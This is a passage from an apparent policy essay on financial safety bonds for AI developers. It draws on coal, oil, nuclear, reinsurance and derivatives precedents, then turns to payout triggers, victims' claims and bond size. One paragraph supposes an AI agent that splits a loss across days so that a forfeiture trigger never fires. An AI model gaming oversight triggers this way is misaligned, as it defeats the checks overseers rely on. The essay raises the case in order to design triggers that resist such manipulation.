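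By October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or, in the Interior Department's view, soon would. Taxpayers didn't have to pay, but mainly because the companies survived and still needed their mining permits. An AI regulator could easily face the same problem as Wyoming. If a struggling developer failed to post its safety bond, suspending its models would cut off the revenue it needed to pay for the bond.

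GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal mines. The Bureau of Land Management had ended it for metal mines on federal land in 2001. The federal mining regulator advised states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds for coal, but withdrew the advice the following year.

### Security that covered too little

Security from outside the company can also fall short. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds and other securities between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators didn't yet know the outcome in the rest. Where they did know, about three in ten securities were too small, although GAO didn't find out by how much.

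Water pollution was one reason mining bonds fell short. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for years, so the original bond includes nothing for treating it. If pollution appears anyway, often late in the mine's life, the operator has to add to the bond when it may have little money left. An AI regulator would presumably refuse to license a model that it expected to cause a catastrophe, and might then make the same mistake by setting the bond as if a catastrophe were impossible.

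Regulators generally review the bond amount at least every two and a half years, and increase it if the company disturbs more land or costs rise. This works while the company is financially healthy. An operator on Navajo land added $5.7 million after a review found that the original estimate had left out some costs. In Utah, regulators reviewed a $445,000 bond in 2014 and called for another $195,000, but the operator had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid. The state still expected the original bond to be enough.

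The worst shortfall came in a different coal scheme, under which federal law makes coal companies pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease. A company can insure itself if it posts enough collateral with the Department of Labor, but the department hadn't made sure that Alpha, James River Coal and Patriot Coal did. When the three went bankrupt, their collateral covered just 3% of what they owed. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020), summarising another GAO report, said the bankruptcies had shifted $865 million of liabilities to a federal trust fund.

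Surety companies, which provided about three-quarters of all coal security in 2017, sometimes fail too. Alabama held $760,000 of bonds from an insolvent surety and had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond. These sums are small, and GAO had earlier rated sureties a low to moderate risk. A big failure is more worrying when many sites depend on the same backer. In 2020 West Virginia asked a court to appoint a receiver for ERP Environmental Fund, a company with more than 100 mining permits, because taking over the sites would have overwhelmed the state's reclamation fund.

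### Did bonds make oil drillers more careful?

The coal bankruptcies show only who pays when a company fails. The best evidence on whether bonds make companies behave better beforehand comes from Texas, where a 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy outside cover for environmental damage. Before then, most drillers could pay a small fee instead.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to measure what changed. Drillers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, so the law took effect for different companies in different months. This helps separate its effect from that of oil price changes, which affect all drillers at once. Boomhower also compared small drillers with large ones, which had less to gain from operating without bonds because they could already pay for most of the damage they might cause.

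Drillers left fewer abandoned wells for the state to plug and broke fewer rules on protecting water. Among small firms, pollution and other environmental outcomes improved substantially, and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and its harm may have exceeded its value. The working-paper version estimated that the law immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of business, mainly small firms, which were also more likely to have poor environmental records.

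This result is close to what Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies predicts, and it is the strongest evidence in this field that required security can change behavior. Part of the improvement came from bad operators leaving. Their exit did little harm in Texas, which had thousands of drillers, but losing even one frontier AI developer would leave the others with noticeably less competition.

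Insurers seem to have helped. The American Economic Association explains that premiums depended on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage. This is some evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers, although an insurer in Texas could learn from thousands of similar wells.

The Texas bonds did much less to provide compensation. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* notes that their size depends on how many wells a company has. Under the 2001 law, a company with 100 or more wells could post $250,000 for all of them. If plugging a well costs $30,000, that bond would cover about 8% of the $3 million needed to plug 100 abandoned wells. Many drillers elsewhere have also posted too little. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that in large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020, companies had $281 million in bonds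 against $1.6 billion in environmental liabilities, by their own estimates.

A bond can therefore deter carelessness even if it is far too small to compensate victims. A few hundred thousand dollars matters to a small driller, especially if an insurer also inspects its finances. A bond would have to be far larger to have the same effect on a company with $131 billion on hand.

### Who should pay to remove offshore platforms?

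Companies that drill in US federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management decides how much security they must post to cover this work. The total cost could be $35 billion to $41 billion, according to the bureau's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). In 2015, the Government Accountability Office found that the security covered less than 8% of the expected cost, mainly because the government had often waived the requirement. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009.

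In 2024 the Biden administration tightened the rules. A company would have to post extra security unless it had an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) or its oil and gas reserves were worth at least three times its decommissioning costs. BOEM expected the rule to raise $6.9 billion in extra security. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed reversing much of the rule and said the change would reduce the burden on the industry by about $6.2 billion.

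Under the proposal, a company would be exempt if it, or any previous owner still liable for the site, had a rating of at least BB−, three notches lower. When BOEM did require security, the 2024 rule's amount, which has a 70% chance of covering the full cost of the work, would be replaced by one with a 50% chance. Initial margin on derivatives has to cover losses with 99% confidence. Even under the 2024 rule, a bond would be too small three times in ten, and a surplus on one company's bond can't cover a shortfall on another's.

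The dispute has split the industry. Some major producers supported the 2024 rule, according to *Interior proposes rolling back bonding requirements for offshore oil and gas* (Bikales, 2026). Big companies often sell ageing platforms to smaller ones but remain liable for clean-up duties that arose before the sale. If the buyer fails, the government can bill the seller, so sellers benefit when buyers have to post bonds.

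IPAA (2026), a trade association for independent producers, objects that the majors could have demanded security when they sold. Many preferred a higher price, and in its view the 2024 rule gives them protection they chose not to buy. The complaint about who benefits is fair. A solvent former owner does protect taxpayers, but only while it can pay, which may be less time than the platform stands. BOEM itself reports that losses have recently increased because of sites with no former owner to charge.

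Companies haven't had to post the extra money. Industry groups and several states sued before the 2024 rule took effect, and in April 2025 a court paused the case at both sides' request. BOEM (2026) took comments until 15 May on the new proposal, which still appears to be pending. More than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning, according to a 2024 GAO report cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*.

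In July 2026 the government also merged BOEM with the bureau that estimates decommissioning costs and enforces decommissioning rules. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that critics say the merger undoes reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. An agency that has to promote drilling may be slower to demand expensive security from drillers, and a government eager to win an AI race could have the same conflict of interest.

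As with the sale of old platforms, a large AI developer could get around a safety bond by selling an outdated but still dangerous model to a small company with few assets. Keeping the original developer liable would discourage this, but the new owner should still have to post a bond in case the original developer fails as well.

### Nuclear power: $500 million insured and $15 billion promised

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because a serious accident is very unlikely but could cost more than any operator can pay. In the 1950s, power companies and their suppliers said they wouldn't build reactors without some limit on their liability. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which was meant to guarantee money for victims and attract private companies.

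At first, private insurers covered $60 million per nuclear accident and the government promised another $500 million. The industry's liability to the public was capped at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how the industry gradually replaced the government. From 1975, Congress made the owner of each large reactor promise up to $5 million after an accident at any reactor. When the 80th reactor got its licence in 1982, those promises came to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, they reached the $560 million limit, which essentially ended the government's share.

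The amounts are now much larger. The figures in this table come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Maximum | Is there a fund before the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | Yes, from insurers |
| Payments from 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion | No |
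| A possible 5% surcharge on those payments | About $750 million | No |

About 97% of the $16.3 billion is therefore a promise to pay later. The legal term for these payments is retrospective premiums, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the arrangement as self-insurance by the industry. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, because in 2005 Congress set a maximum of $95.8 million per reactor but let owners pay no more than $15 million per reactor a year. Both limits rise with inflation.

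Nuclear plant owners' promises to pay have better backing than coal self-bonds. Each owner must prove every year that it could pay. NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* lists the acceptable evidence, including a surety bond, a letter of credit or government securities in escrow. An owner can also use a certified cash flow statement, which is much weaker evidence because it depends on the owner's own finances. FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* explains that if an owner doesn't pay, the regulator pays on its behalf and then tries to recover the money. The government therefore bears the risk of an owner's bankruptcy rather than the victims.

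The insured layer worked well after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Some families sent back money they hadn't used. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million available, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

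No US accident has yet required payments from the promised layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. It might also be too small. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the plant's owner paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times the US maximum. If damage exceeded that maximum, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

Friedman's plan for AI developers to cover each other's catastrophes resembles the $15 billion that reactor operators promise under Price-Anderson, but there are far fewer developers than reactors. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match that amount. Price-Anderson also capped the nuclear industry's liability in return for its contributions, whereas Treasury Secretary Bessent has refused to shield AI developers.

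The nuclear rules also require separate funding for containment. After Three Mile Island, the regulator began requiring at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to cover stabilising and decontaminating the reactor. An AI bond could likewise reserve money for containment, so that victims' lawsuits couldn't use it up.

### Do clean-up duties come before creditors?

If a company goes bankrupt without having posted enough security for its clean-up, a regulator may still try to make the estate pay. Courts in the United States and Canada have differed on how far the estate's duty to pay extends.

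Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt in 1981. It had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in leaking containers at its New York site. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property that costs more than it is worth, so Quanta's trustee abandoned the site, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York had to clean up the site. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law that reasonably protects the public from identified hazards.

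The ruling didn't say where the money should come from, and many lower courts have since applied it only to immediate dangers. Even when courts make the estate pay, secured lenders generally keep their claim on their collateral. The usual problem, as bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet describes it in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), is that the money is already gone.

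Canada's Supreme Court went further in the case of Redwater Energy, an Alberta oil company with 127 wells, pipelines and facilities. Its main lender, ATB, had a secured loan. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Overturns Alberta Court of Appeal*, the trustee planned to sell the productive wells for the secured creditors and leave many unproductive ones to an industry fund for orphan wells. Two Alberta courts allowed the plan.

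The Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower courts by 5 to 2 in January 2019. It held that the estate had to meet the company's clean-up duties even if secured creditors received less, as Goodmans' *Redwater Decision* explains. Federal law let trustees renounce polluted property, but Blakes' *Supreme Court of Canada Overturns Alberta Court of Appeal in Redwater Decision* (2019) says the majority read that rule as protecting only the trustee's own money, without releasing the estate from its clean-up duties.

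Suppose an AI developer is in liquidation with $2 billion of assets, all pledged to lenders who are owed $3 billion. A regulator orders the trustee to guard the model's weights and destroy spare copies, which will cost $200 million. Under the Canadian approach, the estate would pay the $200 million first and leave $1.8 billion for the lenders. In the United States, the trustee probably couldn't abandon the servers, but unless a court made the lenders contribute, they could take the whole $2 billion and leave the government to pay for the work.

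Redwater would help much less with compensation. The court treated the regulator as enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt, so the clean-up work wasn't a claim that had to wait with those of other creditors. A victim's claim for damages would still have to wait. The Canadian rule could therefore replace part of a containment bond, if the estate had cash on hand to start work immediately, but not a bond for victims.

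### Reinsurance trusts

Insurers often pay another company, a reinsurer, to take on part of their risk. If a US insurer expects a reinsurer to cover $100 million of its hurricane claims, it wants to count that $100 million when it shows regulators it is solvent. When the reinsurer is foreign and unlicensed, state rules have traditionally allowed this only if the reinsurer posts collateral for the full amount, commonly in a trust at a US bank. Regulators have relaxed the rule for many financially strong reinsurers, including those from the EU and Britain.

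The trust gives the insurer unusually quick access to the assets. Under New York's rules, the insurer can withdraw them at any time and needs only to give the bank written notice. Its contract with the reinsurer limits how it may use them, but the two sides can dispute that after the withdrawal. If the reinsurer goes bankrupt, the assets are already in a trust that the insurer can draw on.

The amount also stays fairly current, because the insurer has a strong reason to check it. If expected claims rise from $100 million to $120 million and the reinsurer doesn't add $20 million, the insurer can't count the missing $20 million and looks weaker to its own regulator. Nobody had a similar reason to watch the black lung collateral. Safety bond rules could give someone a reason to check, for example by making a cloud company liable for a developer's accidents unless it had checked that the bond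 was in place.

These trusts can still fail if nobody checks the assets. Beechwood Re, a reinsurer, filled trusts for the US insurer CNO Financial partly with investments tied to Platinum Partners, a hedge fund that collapsed in 2016. CNO had to take back the insurance business and recorded a loss. In 2023, insurers that had used Vesttoo, a start-up that arranged reinsurance, discovered that letters of credit supposedly worth billions of dollars were forged. A regulator that accepts a letter of credit for a safety bond should confirm it directly with the bank.

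### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

The schemes differ in whether the security would survive the company's failure, whether there was enough of it, and whether anyone kept the amount up to date.

| Security | Independent of the company? | Enough money? | Kept up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal self-bonds | No | Only if the company survives | Reviewed, but hard to replace in a crisis |
| Other coal bonds | Mostly | In about seven in ten known cases | Usually every two and a half years |
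| Black lung collateral | Yes | No, only 3% in three large bankruptcies | No |
| Texas well bonds | Yes | Often not | Changes with the number of wells |
| Nuclear insurance | Yes | Yes at Three Mile Island | Yes, as insurers could offer more |
| Nuclear promises | Partly, with government backing | Untested | Rises with inflation |
| Reinsurance trusts | Yes, if the assets are genuine | Usually | Yes, because the insurer needs it |

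Independence seems to matter most for a large developer, because officials are tempted to trust companies that look too big to fail. Peabody and Arch looked strong enough to guarantee their own obligations until coal prices fell. Exempting rich developers would repeat the coal regulators' mistake, even though Anthropic's $131 billion looks more reassuring than the coal companies' finances did. But the black lung case shows that independence isn't enough by itself.

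Setting the right bond amount is much harder for AI than for coal or oil. Every mine and platform will eventually need cleaning up, so the bond is mostly a way of saving for an inevitable expense. BOEM also bases its estimates on what companies spent on earlier decommissioning. A mine that will need $50 million of cleanup has the same expected cost as an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. But a $50 million bond would cover the mine's entire cleanup and only 1% of the damage if the AI system caused it.

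It is also easier to tell when to return a mining company's bond than an AI developer's. The mining company has to show that plants have grown successfully on the site for five years, or ten in dry areas, and an inspector can visit the site to check. If thieves copied a developer's model, no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone, so the regulator might never know when it was safe to release the bond.

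One AI cost does resemble mine reclamation. Any developer that shuts down will have to secure or delete its models, and the cost is fairly predictable. If it took 100 security staff two years at $500,000 each per year, the work would cost $100 million plus servers. A regulator could require a guarantee from a third party for that amount now and raise it as the developer trained more models. The regulator would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

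## When would the bond pay, and who would decide?

Market prices usually show what a failed bank owes on a swap, but arguments about who caused an AI accident, who was careless and how much each victim lost could take years. Unless someone can decide before those arguments end whether the bond's conditions for payment have been met, victims could wait almost as long as they would without a bond.

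### How traders calculate what a failed bank owes

Suppose the bank in the earlier swap example fails and the property company ends the swap. The 1992 version of ISDA's master agreement offers a method called Market Quotation, in which the company asks leading dealers what they would charge to take the bank's place. If four dealers quote $24 million, $25 million, $26 million and $29 million, the company drops the highest and lowest and averages the other two, which gives $25.5 million. That figure goes into the close-out netting, along with any payments the bank has missed. If fewer than three dealers respond, the company must make a reasonable estimate of its loss.

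The 2002 version replaced this with a more flexible calculation that can use quotes, market data or a model. Sidley's *English Court Rules on 2002 ISDA Master Close-Out Provisions* (2018) explains that both the method and the result must be objectively reasonable. Under the 1992 version, English courts asked only whether the decision was rational. If the calculation contains an error and the parties can't agree on a correction, a court decides, according to Simmons & Simmons' *High Court restricts re-calculation of termination amount*.

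These methods work badly when nobody is trading. The insurer Assured had sold Lehman's London arm 28 credit default swaps on mortgage and business-loan securities, and ended them in July 2009. It invited 11 bidders to an auction that September, but none bid. Assured then forecast what it would have paid out over the life of the swaps and concluded that Lehman owed it more than $20 million. Lehman's experts reconstructed market prices and concluded that Assured owed $485 million.

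In *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) (In Admin.) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2023), the judge accepted Assured's forecast. Once the auction had failed, the contract let Assured use any reasonable method, and Lehman hadn't shown that reliable market prices existed at the time. *Lehman Brothers Can't Undo Trial Loss Over Crisis-Era CDS* (Perera, 2024) reported that an appeals court upheld the decision in March 2024, almost 15 years after Assured ended the swaps. Claims on an AI safety bond would probably start with the same kind of dispute between experts.

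### A committee that rules on defaults

A credit default swap pays out only after someone decides that the borrower has defaulted. Buyers and sellers used to settle this between themselves, and one dispute could hold up a whole chain of trades. Since 2009, regional committees have decided for everyone who trades on standard terms.

ISDA's *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review by the law firm Linklaters, describes how these committees work. Dealers and investment firms vote, and the most important decisions need at least 80% of the vote. If neither side reaches 80%, three outside experts hear both sides and decide. An auction of the borrower's debt then sets the payout. If the debt sells for 30 cents on the dollar, the seller of a $10 million swap pays $7 million.

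The committees are fast compared with a court. Over five years they received 142 questions and answered about 57% of them within 30 days. But their members often hold swaps whose value depends on the vote. The review considered this conflict of interest the greatest risk to the system, though it didn't accuse anyone of voting for profit. ISDA (2026) has since announced an independent administrator for the committees and plans to move towards decision-makers who don't trade in the market. A panel for AI bonds should have that rule from the start and exclude developers, their investors and anyone who owns the bonds.

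Even experts can disagree about whether an event meets a written definition. In October 2025, a trader asked whether Ardagh Packaging Finance had restructured its debt. Enough of its noteholders had agreed to a deal to bind the rest, but the company hadn't completed it. Only four of the committee's 11 voting members thought this counted as a restructuring, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Decision Ardagh Packaging Finance PLC* (2025). The question went to three senior barristers, who unanimously decided that it did. Arnold (2025), in *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions*, put the value of the affected contracts at more than $3.5 billion.

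The losing side had argued that an unfinished deal should count only if the remaining steps were minor. Its lawyer phrased this test in several ways, such as whether a step was administrative, material or likely to happen. The Determinations Committee's External Review Panel replied in its *Decision* (2025) that a test "which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive". California's definition of catastrophic risk, which depends on whether a model could contribute materially to a disaster, would be a poor trigger for the same reason.

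The barristers didn't rule until 15 December, and the committee didn't publish final auction terms until March 2026 (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, *Ardagh Packaging Finance plc*, 2026). It therefore took five months to settle the auction terms in a dispute about a few published documents. The committees also rely on information that is public or that they can publish, so a borrower may default without leaving enough evidence for them to declare it. This would be a bigger problem with AI, because the developer would hold the best evidence, the records of what its model did.

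### Catastrophe bonds in two hurricanes and a pandemic

A catastrophe bond can avoid most of these arguments by tying payment to a measurement. In 2024, the World Bank issued one that gave Jamaica $150 million of hurricane cover. The terms divided the area around the island into 19 boxes and set a central air pressure threshold for each, since lower pressure is a sign of a stronger storm. If a storm crossed a box with a central pressure below that box's threshold, Jamaica would receive between 30% and 100% of the money.

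Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. AIR Worldwide, an independent firm, checked the storm's path and pressure using data from the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). Nine days after landfall, the firm confirmed that Jamaica would receive the full payout from its catastrophe bond (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026). The money arrived on 1 December, just under five weeks after the storm (World Bank, *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane*, 2025).

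The same bond had paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Beryl crossed six of the 19 boxes, but its pressure wasn't low enough in any of them to trigger a payout. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported that the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, put the damage and losses at 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP and noted that the country had narrowly missed a $45 million payout. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between the measurement and the loss. Jamaica coped partly because it had other insurance and savings. It bought a larger catastrophe bond in 2026.

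The World Bank's pandemic bonds, meant to help poor countries respond to outbreaks, were slow to pay because they combined several measurements. An outbreak had to reach a certain size, spread to enough countries and keep growing fast enough. China reported the first Covid cases on 31 December 2019, but the last condition, rapid growth in poor countries, wasn't met until April, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*. On 27 April the fund behind the bonds allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

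Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) notes that critics had long called the bonds' payout conditions slow and complicated. Payment also depended on reported cases. When the bonds paid out, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). A country that can't afford many tests will report few cases, however many people are ill. A trigger based on the number of reported AI incidents would have the same weakness.

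Hurricanes are also easier than AI accidents because nobody has to prove who caused them.

### Five triggers for one blackout

Suppose a developer has put $1 billion into a trust for victims. In March 2028 a customer rents one of its AI agents, pretends to have permission to test a power company's security, and uses the agent to break into the company's control systems. About 800,000 homes lose power for three days. The power company suffers $300 million of damage, and households and businesses lose another $900 million.

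The customer has no money. The developer replies that the customer lied and broke the terms of use, and that the power company had ignored a known security flaw. The table shows what five kinds of trigger might do, though the times in it are guesses.

| Trigger | Who decides? | When does money move? | How much do victims get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | A judge or jury | After three to six years | The losses for which the developer is liable, possibly none |
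| Regulator's finding | A public authority | After six months to two years, or longer if the developer sues | Up to $1 billion, depending on the rules |
| Blackout affecting more than a million homes | An independent calculation agent | Never | Nothing |
| More than $5 billion of AI losses across the industry in a year | A firm that collects loss data | Only if other accidents bring the total to $5 billion | Up to $1 billion |
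| Freeze first, pay later | A public authority, then a court | The freeze takes days and payment takes years | The same as with a court judgment |

A court judgment is the most careful of these triggers, but it may leave most of the bond unused. A jury might assign 50% of the blame to the customer, 20% to the power company and 30% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe the power company $90 million. Many businesses that lost only income would get nothing, because US courts usually reject such claims against a careless party they had no dealings with. A different trigger wouldn't help them unless the bond could also pay people with no legal claim.

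A regulator could decide sooner and ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent sent the commands that cut off the power. But a regulator that had licensed the model might be reluctant to admit that it was dangerous. The developer might also claim a right to a jury. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud through its in-house judges, because defendants were entitled to a jury trial. A bond that pays compensation under terms the developer accepted in advance is different from a penalty, but a developer about to lose $1 billion would probably still argue that the ruling applied.

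The blackout trigger fails here for the same reason that Jamaica's bond failed after Beryl. A sliding scale would help. If the payout rose steadily from 30% at 500,000 homes to 100% at 1.5 million, the bond would release $510 million for this blackout. But an ice storm can also cut off power to 800,000 homes, so the bond would have to pay for ice storms too or require proof that AI caused the blackout, which is slow to obtain.

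Reti and Weil, in AI Frontiers, suggest measuring what the AI does instead, such as whether it gains access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. In this case the agent was following a customer's instructions, so that trigger might not apply either. They also note that an industry-wide index avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Somebody would still have to decide which losses were due to AI.

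Their preferred early design may be a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to pay it out. This would stop the money from going back to investors before the trial, but it wouldn't pay victims any sooner. It also adds little if the developer's money is already in an irrevocable trust.

A better version would match the proof required to the harm a mistake would do. Freezing the bond for a month by mistake costs the developer very little, because the government bonds in the trust keep earning interest, so a credible report of an incident should be enough to freeze it. The authority could release a small part, say $50 million, for containment once technical investigators confirmed that the developer's model was involved. Another $100 million could cover urgent needs, as insurers' payments did after Three Mile Island. The remaining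 $850 million would stay in the trust until there was a finding of liability.

Derivatives traders already accept that an early trigger will sometimes be wrong. Under ISDA's definitions, a petition to wind up a company can count as a bankruptcy if a court hasn't dismissed it within 30 days, even if the court dismisses it on day 31.

An independent panel could make the early decisions. It should answer one yes-or-no question by a fixed deadline and leave a claims administrator to determine the amount of each victim's loss. The developer should be able to give evidence and appeal, but an appeal shouldn't delay the money for containment.

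### Hiding incidents and causing them

A developer that will lose its own money when an accident becomes public has a reason to hide it. Suppose a developer discovers that its model caused a disaster and thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone else will find out. If it reports the accident, it loses its $1 billion bond. If it keeps quiet, it loses $300 million on average, plus 30% of any penalty for hiding the accident. Reporting would cost less only if the penalty were more than about $2.3 billion, far above the $1 million limit in California's SB 53.

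The bond's rules could instead reward honesty. A developer that reported an accident promptly might pay only for the losses that victims proved, while one caught hiding an accident would forfeit the whole bond. Any money left over would go to a shared fund for other victims. If the proven losses came to $250 million, reporting would cost slightly less than hiding, even without an additional penalty. Raising the chance of discovery would help more. If cloud companies had to keep independent records and employees could earn rewards for reporting accidents, that chance might rise to 60%, and hiding would cost an average of $600 million.

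If a bond uses investors' money, a developer that expects the bond to pay its legal bills has less reason to hide an accident and might even exaggerate one. The investors would have a reason to dispute every claim.

People can also trigger a payout on purpose. In 2018, the American homebuilder Hovnanian agreed to skip an interest payment it could afford. In return, it got cheap financing from an investment firm holding credit default swaps that would pay out on the default. Hovnanian made the payment in the end, but ISDA tightened its definitions in response to the episode. A safety bond is less vulnerable to this if it pays only for actual losses, because then nobody can profit from an accident simply by owning a contract.

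Alston warned that an AI agent might also learn to avoid a trigger. If an operator forfeited its bond whenever its agent lost more than $1 million of other people's money in a day, an agent trained to protect the bond might spread a $1.5 million loss over two days. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Alston's paper considers which triggers resist such manipulation and where people still need to use judgment.

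### Thousands of claims on one fund

If the accident bankrupts the developer, victims will probably need to claim against both the bond and the estate. A trust that holds the bond outside the estate can set its own claims procedure, but the estate has to follow bankruptcy law.

The court sets a deadline for filing claims. It requires direct notice to creditors the company knows about, but an advertisement may be enough for everyone else. Anyone who files late without a good excuse usually gets nothing. When the Californian power company PG&E went bankrupt after a series of wildfires, the judge extended the deadline by more than two months because so many survivors hadn't filed. People harmed by AI could miss a deadline even more easily, because they might not know AI was involved.

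A filed claim counts as valid unless somebody objects. If calculating a disputed claim would delay the case too long, the bankruptcy judge can estimate it. The judge could estimate the power company's $300 million of damage, but can't set the final payment for an injury or death. Those victims have a right to a jury trial in another court. If the blackout injured 2,000 people, each trial took a week and ten judges heard nothing else, the trials would take almost four years. Most victims in such cases therefore settle for a standard amount based on the type of injury.

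Bankruptcy judges can still estimate total injury claims to see whether a reorganisation plan is affordable, but these estimates can differ as much as the valuations in the Assured case. Garlock, which made gaskets containing asbestos, went bankrupt in 2010. Lawyers for the victims estimated its liability for one type of cancer at $1 billion or more. The judge put it at $125 million in 2014, and the company later agreed to settle for about $480 million.

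People who haven't been hurt yet are harder to include. In the 1990s, a representative claimed about $100 million from the bankrupt aircraft maker Piper for people who would be injured in future crashes of planes it had already built. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because nobody could identify those people or connect them to Piper before the bankruptcy. People harmed in 2031 by a model stolen in 2027 would be in much the same position. In 1994, Congress created a procedure that pays future victims through a trust and gives them a representative in court, but it covers only asbestos. A safety bond should name future victims as beneficiaries from the start, since bankruptcy law may not recognise their claims.

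The trust then must not spend everything on the first claimants. The trust for victims of the asbestos company Johns-Manville started by paying claims in full, ran short of cash within about two years and later cut its payments to 10% of each claim's value. Suppose the $1 billion AI trust faces $1.2 billion of valid claims now and expects another $800 million later. It could pay everyone 50 cents on the dollar. If it paid today's victims as much as it could, they would get 83 cents and later victims nothing. It could start at 40 cents and pay more once it had a better idea of the total.

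Insurers would compete with other claimants for the same money. If an insurer paid for the power company's $300 million of damage, it could normally take over the company's claim. The trust could pay insurers last, since they, unlike injured households, charged premiums for taking this risk.

### When does an unused bond go back?

A developer can switch off its own copy of a model in a day, but stolen copies may survive, and malicious code the model wrote might remain unnoticed in a power company's computers for years. The bond should therefore cover harm from any model the developer operated while the bond was in force, even if victims discover the harm after the developer shuts the model down. Insurers distinguish policies like this from cheaper ones that cover only claims made before the policy ends.

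Catastrophe bonds offer a limited version of this protection. Many let the sponsor keep investors' money past the bond's end date while it counts the losses from a disaster that happened before that date. This wouldn't help if the disaster happened afterward.

One solution is to return the bond in stages. Suppose a withdrawn model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in its first year of retirement, and the chance halves each year. About 97% of the total risk will have passed after five years, so the trust could reasonably return most of the money by then. But the risk from a stolen copy might not fall so steadily. It would probably fall if defences improved and criminals could download better models for free, and it could rise if cheaper chips let more people run the copy.

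The regulator could return bonds on different schedules. If an independent auditor's records showed that a developer had kept its weights secure, the developer might recover its bond over five years. If the weights had been stolen or publicly released, it might have to buy replacement cover or pay part of the bond into a permanent shared fund before getting the money back. This would also encourage developers to guard their weights. But it would give them another reason to hide a theft, so the trust should be able to reclaim any money a developer recovered by lying.

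The refund schedule has to be in the trust document from the beginning. If the developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will want the refund as soon as possible, and the people who might need the money in 2035 won't be in court to object.

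## How large should the bond be, and what would it cost?

A regulator that can't tell when the danger from a model has passed will also struggle to decide how much money the developer should post. The formula derivatives traders use to set collateral gives useless answers for AI disasters.

### Why the margin formula doesn't work

Initial margin on a derivative has to cover the loss in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods. Suppose a developer's systems have a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and otherwise cause none. The systems cause no harm in 99.5% of years, so a bond that only has to cover the harm in 99% of years can be zero. If the regulator requires 99.9% instead, the bond has to be the full $100 billion. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $500 million a year.

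For the swap in the earlier example, raising the standard from 99% to 99.9% increases the margin from $17.7 million to about $23.5 million. Swap losses can be any size, and slightly larger ones are slightly rarer, so a stricter standard requires a little more margin. The AI developer here faces either no loss or an enormous one, so experts who nearly agree on the risk can arrive at very different bonds. Under a 99% standard, an estimated yearly chance of disaster of 0.9% would require no bond, while an estimate of 1.1% would require $100 billion.

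The length of the period matters just as much. Over ten days, the chance of the disaster is about 0.014%, so even a 99.9% standard would produce a bond of zero. Over five years, the chance is about 2.5%, and a 99% standard would require the full $100 billion. Traders use ten days because they can usually replace a failed firm's contracts in about that time. A developer can't recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published, so the right period is probably years, though nobody can say how many.

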